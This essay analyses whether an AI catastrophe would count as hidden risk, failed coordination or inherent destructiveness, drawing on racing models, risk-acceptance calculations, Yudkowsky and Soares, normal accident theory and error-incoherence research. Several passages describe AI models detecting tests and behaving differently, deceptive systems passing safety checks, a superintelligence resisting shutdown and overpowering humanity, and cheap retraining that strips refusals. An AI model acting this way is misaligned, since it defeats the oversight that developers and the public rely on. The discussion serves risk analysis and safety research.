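Most of what remains unknown is about particular models. General warnings do not cover which aims a model has learned, which skills its testers have failed to bring out, or what it will do with more permissions. Testing may not reveal these things either, because AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some behave differently when they do. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell which of two conversations was the test about 83 per cent of the time.

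A hazard that a model conceals is harder to find than an ordinary fault, because good test results may be part of the concealment. But once researchers have shown that models can conceal hazards, developers know of the possibility, even if they can't tell whether a particular model is doing it. They can then raise their estimate of P(not A) for any safety case that relies on tests. The risk is no longer hidden in Bostrom's sense, and a developer who ignores the possibility has overlooked a published warning.

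An AI hazard could still be hidden even though people have warned that AI might be dangerous. If such a vague warning counted as knowledge of every danger, the strangelet risk would not be hidden either, since physicists had discussed it in print. A better test is whether the warning is specific and credible enough to change what a careful person would do. Warnings about flawed rewards and deceptive behaviour pass this test, because developers can respond by changing how they train, test and restrict their systems. Shah and colleagues describe a case in which an AI system designs a compound with destructive properties that neither it nor anyone else suspects. A warning about that case would not pass unless someone could say which compounds to avoid.

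## Bad luck or failed coordination

Bostrom counts something as a Type-0 vulnerability only if the danger was hidden and the people who went ahead would have done so even if they had been well coordinated. The general hazards of AI are public knowledge, so anyone classifying an AI catastrophe would have to ask why the developers launched their system anyway.

### The race in Bostrom's note

One possible reason is a race to build superintelligence, which Bostrom classes as Type-2a in a note. In this scenario, the leading developer launches too early to avoid losing its lead to a more reckless rival, so the developer who causes the disaster may be the more careful of the two.

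He cites a mathematical model of such races from a paper he co-wrote, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a level of capability, c, which chance sets between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

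Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they see a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If n teams all choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But 1/n of the time it would have won anyway, in which case the cut only raises the probability of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero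 if µ is at least as large as en.

If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader only has to worry about the second-place team, which trails it by a gap Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so it will overtake if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e, where the second team gains nothing by overtaking. This means the leader takes more risk when the second team is closer.

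The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2, meaning teams can differ in skill by twice as much as a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
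| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams make these races more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does information about the teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut corners. But extra teams can make a race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity, and merging teams to reduce their number.

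The teams in this model know exactly how much risk they are taking. They could choose complete safety, and a single merged team would, because it would lose only time, which has no value in the model. Every disaster in the model is therefore a coordination failure by construction. The model shows how sensible people could take a large risk that they all understand, but it is not evidence that a real AI catastrophe would happen this way. It also differs from Bostrom's note, where the rival is less careful than the leader. In the model, all teams have the same values, and the pressure to take risks comes from how much they dislike losing.

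### A developer and a less careful rival

In a simplified version of the situation in the note, a successful launch is worth 1 to everyone and a catastrophe is worth −99. If the risk is p, the expected value of launching is (1 − p) − 99p, or 1 − 100p. If people coordinated, they would launch only when they believed the risk was below 1 per cent.

Suppose that a developer expects a rival to launch at a risk of 10 per cent, and expects to share the benefit equally whoever succeeds. Letting the rival launch is worth 1 − 10, or −9. If the developer can launch its own system first at a risk of 5 per cent, that is worth −4. The world would do better if neither launched, which is worth 0, but the developer can't bring that about. It therefore prefers to launch first at any risk below 10 per cent.

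If a catastrophe follows a launch at a believed risk of between 1 and 10 per cent, it is a coordination failure, because a coordinated world would have waited. If the developer believed that the risk was under 1 per cent and it was really much higher, a coordinated world with the same belief would have launched too, and the catastrophe is Type-0. (On a strict reading of "default outcome", the true risk would have to be close to certainty.)

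The example assumes that the rival is sure to launch. If the developer thinks this has probability h, holding back is worth −9h, and the developer will launch at any risk below (1 + 9h) per cent. That limit is 1 per cent if the developer is sure the rival will wait and 10 per cent if it is sure the rival will launch. A developer that overestimates the chance of its rival launching will therefore accept risks it would otherwise reject.

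Another assumption, shared with the racing model, is that no one launches after the first developer does. If the rival launches anyway, a developer that goes first with a 5 per cent risk only adds to the rival's 10 per cent, for a total of about 14.5 per cent.

Equal sharing is probably the least realistic assumption. Suppose a successful developer gains an extra 10 for itself, in profit or prestige. It will then launch at any risk below 10 per cent even if it has no rivals, because 11 × (1 − p) exceeds 99p below that point. In another note, Bostrom describes this kind of problem, in which the person who takes the risk gets a private benefit while the whole world bears the danger. He doubts that urging such people to be cautious would work very well, and thinks the solution may require stronger global governance.

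The size of the private gain affects what kind of agreement would work. If developers share the benefit equally, each would hold back if it were sure the others would, so a reliable way of checking on one another might be enough. Suppose instead that two developers each stand to gain the extra 10 by launching first, and each can launch at a risk of 8 per cent. The first to launch can expect 2.2, and the other −7. If both race with an even chance of winning, each can expect −2.4, which is worse than the 0 they would get by waiting. Yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and checking would not be enough without penalties for launching.

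In the example, the developer also has only its own estimate to act on. Suppose ten developers study similar systems. Nine put the risk at 5 per cent, while the tenth puts it at 0.5 per cent and launches. Bostrom notes that when many people can each take such a step unilaterally, somebody is likely to take it. If the ten had pooled their judgements, they would probably have waited. A resulting catastrophe would be a coordination failure, even though the developer that caused it sincerely believed the risk was under 1 per cent.

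### How much risk would a coordinated world accept?

The limit of 1 per cent depends on assuming that a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as success is good. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones tries to work out a limit from how people value money and life. He imagines a planner who can use an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. The planner should keep using it as long as the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life.

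A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. With the planner's figures, the planner uses the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, the planner uses the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher, and accepts a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner never uses the AI. Jones says he made up the yearly risks for illustration.

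In a second version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept. "Longer lives" means that AI also raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
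| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more because they offset the risk of death directly. Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 3 and infinite consumption, it falls to 0.9 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives and rises to 91 per cent if AI does.

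Jones points out that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse and so accept less risk. He also leaves out work to make AI safer, which he takes up in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). There he calculates that Americans would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. A coordinated world would therefore probably spend heavily on safety before deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It might also wait. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's earlier model to include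 pauses, and later corrected an error in the code. In the corrected version, it is best to pause in some cases.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts much higher risks. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching increases life expectancy as long as 1,400 × (1 − x) is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

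That comparison ignores the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time implies that the world should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.22 and the world should launch at a risk of about 10 per cent. It would wait a little over seven years if the risk started at 50 per cent, and about three years if it started at 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, another year's work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about the same share of people would die during that year. If safety work removed only 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the world should launch at a risk of more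 than 50 per cent.

In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have built AGI and can study the actual system. It then slows as they solve the easier problems. In many cases the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

These results are based only on the interests of people alive today. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk but left it out. In the online discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his says he would not call this focus on people alive today the correct moral stance. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for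 accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### A risk that people accept knowingly

Suppose that a united world agrees with Jones's planner, with γ at 2 and longer lives in prospect, and launches a system that it correctly believes has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. The launch goes wrong. The disaster is bad luck in Bostrom's sense, since no rivalry was involved, but it isn't Type-0, because everyone knew about the risk. It isn't Type-2a either, because nobody had an incentive to act against the common interest. The two halves of the Type-0 definition, bad luck and a hidden risk, usually seem to go together because a well-coordinated world would normally refuse a serious risk if it knew about one. If such a world would accept the risk, a disaster can be bad luck even though the risk was known.

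A coordination failure is hard to diagnose because it depends on how much risk the world would have accepted. If a launch at a believed risk of 5 per cent ends in catastrophe, that is a coordination failure if the world would have refused any risk above 1 per cent, but bad luck if it would have accepted 29 per cent. To tell which, investigators would have to determine how much people value longer lives, greater wealth and future generations.

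People would disagree about how much risk to accept. Jones observes that poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk, and Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally benefit from an earlier launch. Developers might accept more risk than the public. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. If every developer agreed to go ahead at such a risk, they would have coordinated with one another but not with everyone else who might die. Bostrom's test refers only to "the key actors", so it matters whether they include the public. His remark about private benefits and worldwide risks suggests that they should.

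Rivalry can also keep a danger hidden. A race would shorten the period just after developers build AGI, when Bostrom expects them to learn the most about its safety. Suppose that six months of study would have exposed a serious flaw, but a developer with a lead of only six weeks launches, sincerely believing that the risk is under 1 per cent. Coordinated developers would have taken the six months and found the flaw, so this case only looks like Type-0. The coordination test should therefore cover whether coordinated developers would still have held the mistaken belief, as well as whether they would have acted on it.

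Some dangers would probably go undetected even with a pause. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80 per cent of the time, while one with a 10 per cent chance passes 90 per cent of the time. Such tests are good at catching terrible systems but poor at distinguishing between moderately dangerous ones. A danger missed by six months of careful testing is a much better candidate for Type-0 than one a rushed developer never looked for.

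### What developers said in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison quotes its main request, that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories he lists include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, both companies endorsed it.

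The signatories worried about intense competitive pressure at a time when companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no single company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a growing consensus among the people building AI, and reports that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

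This is good evidence that competition matters. We would expect people in Bostrom's race to keep building while asking someone else to make everybody slow down. Häggström also accuses Amodei of arguing for acceleration, but someone can run a company that builds AI quickly and still want an agreement that would let all companies slow down. If these developers caused a catastrophe by taking a risk they had wanted an agreement to prevent, it would fit Type-2a much better than Type-0.

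The statement doesn't show what its signatories would do if they were coordinated, though. Signing it requires little sacrifice, and it is convenient for a company to blame its rivals for risks that it might have taken anyway. The statement calls only for the ability to control the pace, not for a stop or a pause, so someone who would accept a 20 per cent risk and someone who would refuse a 1 per cent risk could both sign it.

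The reasons people give for rejecting a slowdown also help distinguish bad luck from failed coordination. Fortune (2026) reports a long-held belief that pausing would give China an advantage. This objection assumes a race, since it would be much weaker if China faced the same restrictions. Some experts therefore suggest an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side accepts limits and can verify the other's compliance. Bostrom's case for speed would apply even to a united world, so a catastrophe that followed from it could be a lost gamble. Others consider the danger negligible. If they were wrong, the disaster could be Type-0, though the many credible warnings about AI count against classifying it that way.

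A government can stop a single company. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were suspended for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. But stopping one developer does not assure it that its rivals have stopped too, which is what the signatories want. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could also act alone by using up its lead on extra precautions, which would avoid many of the problems of a government ban, although he estimates any lead is currently only a few months. A pause of that length would be weak evidence about what the company would do without rivals, because it would end when they caught up. An agreement that all the leading developers could verify would be a better test. If they kept going at the same pace under such an agreement, rivalry would not have been their main reason for taking the risk.

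## Inherent destructiveness

Unlike ignorance and rivalry, which are facts about people, inherent destructiveness is a property of the technology. A disaster belongs in this category if the technology would do great damage in almost anyone's hands, however well-intentioned and careful they were.

Bostrom comes close to this idea when he calls Type-0 devastation "technology-fated". He doesn't explain the phrase, but his other types suggest that an outcome is technology-fated to the extent that it would stay the same if the users changed. "Easy nukes" would do little harm in a population where nobody wanted to destroy a city, and "safe first strike" would do little if governments could trust one another. But if a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, the first test would kill everyone no matter who carried it out or why. Courts sometimes reason similarly when they impose strict liability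 for activities such as blasting, where reasonable care does not remove the danger.

Care here means care in using the technology, not a decision to leave it alone. On Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand, people who understood fire could protect themselves by never making a spark in oxygen, but any spark they did make would be just as dangerous. A technology is also inherently destructive only in relation to a particular kind of world. Nielsen at first thought that physics and a civilization's level of technology determined whether it had a "recipe for ruin", his name for a simple, immensely destructive technology that is nearly impossible to govern. He later decided that accidents of history matter as well. For example, whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it.

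### Size, ease of use and permanence

Inherent destructiveness depends on whether a technology does harm even when people use it competently, not on how much harm it could do. A burst dam can kill thousands, but competent engineers can keep a dam standing for a century. Leaded petrol does much less harm on any one day, but it pollutes the air no matter who burns it or how carefully they drive.

Inherent destructiveness is also distinct from ease of use. Bostrom describes two projects, "moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom", that would each take a team of five a year. Only the second, which produces a pathogen, clearly makes the world vulnerable. Bostrom thinks "moderately easy bio-doom" would probably destroy civilization within a few years, since groups such as Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have already sought biological weapons. He concludes that a Type-1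 vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm.

Neither technology is inherently destructive in the strict sense. Five researchers who made the pathogen and kept it securely locked away would harm nobody. Civilization would probably still fall, because some other team would release it. The outcome therefore depends on who uses the technology, even if the world almost certainly contains people who would release the pathogen.

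How easy a technology is to use can also depend on things outside it, such as access to materials. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, knew a bomb-making method so simple that he refused to describe it. The method has not led to such bombs because plutonium is still hard to get.

Destruction need not be permanent either. If world GDP fell by more than half for eleven years and then recovered completely, Bostrom would count that as civilizational devastation. Some permanent losses, such as the extinction of one beetle species, would hardly disturb civilization.

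### Small risks that add up

A technology can ruin its users by default even if each use is unlikely to cause a disaster. If each use has an independent probability p of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 per cent per use, 100 uses carry a 63 per cent chance of disaster. A series of 100 inventions with a 1 per cent risk each would carry the same chance, but a single popular technology could reach 100 uses in an afternoon. A million tasks with a one-in-a-million risk each also carry a 63 per cent chance.

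The Cold War may be an example. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. A risk of 1.5 per cent a year adds up to about an even chance of war over 45 years. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

The formula works only if each use carries its own independent chance of disaster. A 1 per cent risk can also mean that people are 99 per cent sure the technology never causes a disaster and see a 1 per cent chance that it always does.

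| Uses | 1 per cent chance of disaster on each use, independently | 1 per cent chance that every use causes disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

The last column fits the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because if the first bomb doesn't, another of the same kind won't either. AI models fall somewhere between the two columns. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so the risks from a million copies are not independent. But a flaw may do harm only in rare circumstances, and each new task is another chance for those circumstances to arise.

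People can also learn from experience. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves after every use, the total risk never reaches 2 per cent, however often people use the technology. Repeated small risks therefore make disaster the default only if users keep taking them without becoming safer. The outcome depends less on the technology itself than it would if the technology ignited the air, because nobody would survive that to learn from it.

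### The argument that nobody could build superintelligence safely

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the strongest case for putting advanced AI in this class. They argue that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Each of the argument's several premises is easier to dispute than the title suggests.

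The argument begins with the claim that machines can become much better than people at every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. Brains must fit inside skulls and run on slow cells, whereas a machine can be larger, run faster and copy itself. Few critics deny that this is physically possible, but some deny that "superintelligence" is a useful concept.

The next premise is that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They choose a training procedure, which adjusts an enormous number of numerical values until the system's outputs score well. Nobody chooses the values individually or fully understands what they do. A developer who discovers that a system has a dangerous aim can't simply delete a line of code to remove it. The premise describes current practice accurately, although researchers can now interpret some of what happens inside models.

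Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training on hard problems produces systems that behave as if they want things, because persistence and planning help to solve such problems. They expect that what the systems want will probably differ from what the developers intended. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sweetness signaled energy. People now make sweeteners with almost no energy in them, which would have been hard to predict from the original pressure to find food. Shah and colleagues are less sure that flawed rewards lead to stable, long-term goals.

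A superintelligence with strange aims could destroy humanity without hating people. It would want energy and materials for its own projects, and people use both. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares think that very few possible aims would be best served by keeping humanity alive and well. An opponent could reply that even a slight concern for people might be enough to spare them, since leaving them one planet would use very little of a superintelligence's resources.

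They also argue that humanity would lose the conflict. They can't say how, but they don't think this weakens the claim, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. The comparison favours their argument, however, because chess players start with equal forces and the outcome depends only on how well they think. A new AI system would start with few resources and might have to wait for slow experiments and factories.

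The last premise is that developers get only one real attempt. They can practise on systems too weak to take over, but their methods then have to work the first time on a system that could. This makes the danger inherent, since on this view even a careful developer would fail, because nobody has the knowledge needed to succeed.

The conclusion needs all six premises. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 53 per cent chance that all six are true. That would be a terrible risk, but it would not justify the word "everyone" in the title. The premises would have to be much more certain to show that the outcome is technology-fated. At 99 per cent each, the chance that all six are true is 94 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put most of them near that level. The premises about strange aims and the single attempt seem the most doubtful,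 because both depend on how much developers can learn from weaker systems.

Their conclusion also assumes current techniques and knowledge. They claim that nobody now knows how to build a safe superintelligence, but not that building one is impossible. On this view, destructiveness is inherent in an attempt made with today's understanding, rather than in artificial intelligence itself.

### Power without a rogue machine

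Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to focus on systems that escape control. People who find a rogue superintelligence implausible may dismiss the whole danger, while those who find it plausible may assume that controlling the system would be enough. He imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. If the system obeys, the danger comes from the knowledge it provides, even though it has not gone rogue.

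Nielsen doubts that training AI systems to refuse such requests would be a lasting solution. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic viruses cost only a few hundred dollars. Armies and open-source groups may also want systems without such limits. Nielsen argues that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about which knowledge a system should withhold. Restricted systems also make good products. Feedback from human raters made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and its success helped start the current AI race.

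In a postscript to the essay, Nielsen says he is not against aligning AI systems or indifferent to rogue ones. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer. Swimmers need arm strength, but one who trained only that would get worse at swimming.

The danger he describes doesn't depend on whether AI systems obey, but it does require someone to ask for the virus or use the new power to dominate others. He expects this to happen, and he hopes that better governance and defensive technologies could help. In Bostrom's terms, this is a mixture of Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities, with superintelligence as the tool that finds the dangerous technologies. It is less determined by the technology itself than the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares predict, since a world with far better institutions might survive it.

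Both arguments describe a danger that their proponents believe anyone can see if they look, so neither describes a hidden risk. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a popular book to warn people about the danger and want an international halt. A superintelligence might still discover a specific recipe for ruin that nobody suspects, and Nielsen thinks it could do so much faster than human scientists. If its users set off the disaster without knowing what they had found, the recipe would be hidden even though the general warning was public.

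### AI as an ordinary technology

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines its own effects. They think AI will change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, and that people can keep control of it without technical breakthroughs. If they are right, the technology itself determines hardly any of AI's effects.

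Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies that deploy AI to prevent most accidents because accidents are bad for business, with regulation filling the gaps. Their main evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads on safety and has done well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety records helped to cause these failures. They consider the case of a fourth company, Tesla, undecided. Four companies make a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible, since people can see a crash and know whose car was involved.

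Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the mechanism fails when people can't trace the harm to a product. Social media companies have competed to make their feeds more compelling, and researchers still dispute how much damage this has done. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

They argue that countries also have reasons to prevent accidents, because the harm falls mostly at home. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race to build unsafe nuclear power stations, and public fear of accidents held the industry back. Their analysis excludes military AI.

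The argument from incentives is weakest for the largest accidents. Other companies can learn from a bankruptcy only if they survive the accident that caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this problem, writing that a firm could be so powerful that its eventual failure would be "little consolation". Their remedy is to stop any one firm from becoming that powerful. The incentives also work poorly for systems that a developer uses only internally, for instance to do its own research, because customers can't switch to a competitor over an accident they never hear about.

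Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the premise about a single attempt by arguing that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. However, a system that only pretended to behave well would pass those tests, and some models can already tell a test from ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that testers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help detect it.

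Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", in a technical sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or one, and further measurements settled which. They think the risk of misalignment is similar, whereas a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war mostly reflects events that nobody can know in advance. In the table of repeated risks, misalignment would belong in the last column.

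This doesn't make the danger smaller. If every superintelligence built with current methods would turn out hostile, the danger would be as inherent as the asteroid's path. Astronomers could track YR4 without being hit by it, but researchers might have to build a superintelligence to find out for certain whether it is hostile. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that research on weaker systems can settle much of the question, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it can.

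*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on an online forum, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. The journalist Derek Thompson's objection is more specific. He accepts that AI's economic effects have so far been ordinary, but thinks its risks are abnormal because AI systems develop new abilities that even their developers did not know about. Of the arguments against AI, this one comes closest to describing a hidden risk.

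Kapoor and Narayanan answer him in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that organisations' slow adoption of AI does not hold attackers back, but argue that the risk of disaster depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. For years, automatic tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, they became a core part of cyber defence. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar work on hospitals, power grids and orders for synthetic DNA, since such defences help wherever an attack comes from. This is a good answer to most emergent abilities, because defenders needn't know in advance which ability will appear. It would not help against a danger like a strangelet, because defenders would have nothing they could protect.

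### Normal accidents

Danger can also come from the way parts fit together, regardless of what the parts are. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at Three Mile Island. A valve there stuck open, but a control room indicator made it appear closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure was unremarkable, but together they caused part of the core to melt.

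Perrow thought that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and automatically, with little slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely makes the others fail. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

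Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. Managers can't easily solve the problem through better organisation either, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict rules set in advance, and it is hard to have both.

In Perrow's theory, accidents are inherent to some systems but need not be catastrophic, because the number of deaths depends on what the system contains, such as radioactive fuel or a few hundred passengers. He therefore weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost without it, and recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons while tolerating aircraft and chemical plants.

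Other researchers have pointed to organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because his supporters can always say that the accident has not happened yet. Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure before something goes wrong.

*Regulating for Normal AI Accidents* applies normal accident theory to AI and argues that even systems with narrow tasks are prone to such accidents, because they often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks and work in complex or competitive surroundings. Their errors could spread quickly and be hard to detect or contain in time. The argument does not depend on AI being superintelligent or having misaligned aims.

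The stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 fits the description. Nielsen notes that markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from it, because regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. In Perrow's terms, a circuit breaker loosens the coupling. This suggests that normal accidents are inherent in a particular arrangement, which people can sometimes change without giving up the technology.

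### Wrong goals or a hot mess

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI system to steadily pursue a wrong goal, while Perrow's theory suggests that failures will be confused. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure is more common and how the balance changes as models improve.

They borrowed a method from statistics. If a model answers the same question many times, its error has two parts:

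error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a rifle always pulls to the left. Variance is error that changes, as when shots scatter around the target. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system would behave in risky situations.

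The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because this might only reflect harder questions needing more reasoning, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose, and this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger models seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to follow it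 reliably.

In an experiment with 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, averaging answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged, up to 32. But averaging can't undo an action that an AI agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason for caution is that incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 of each, incoherence rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

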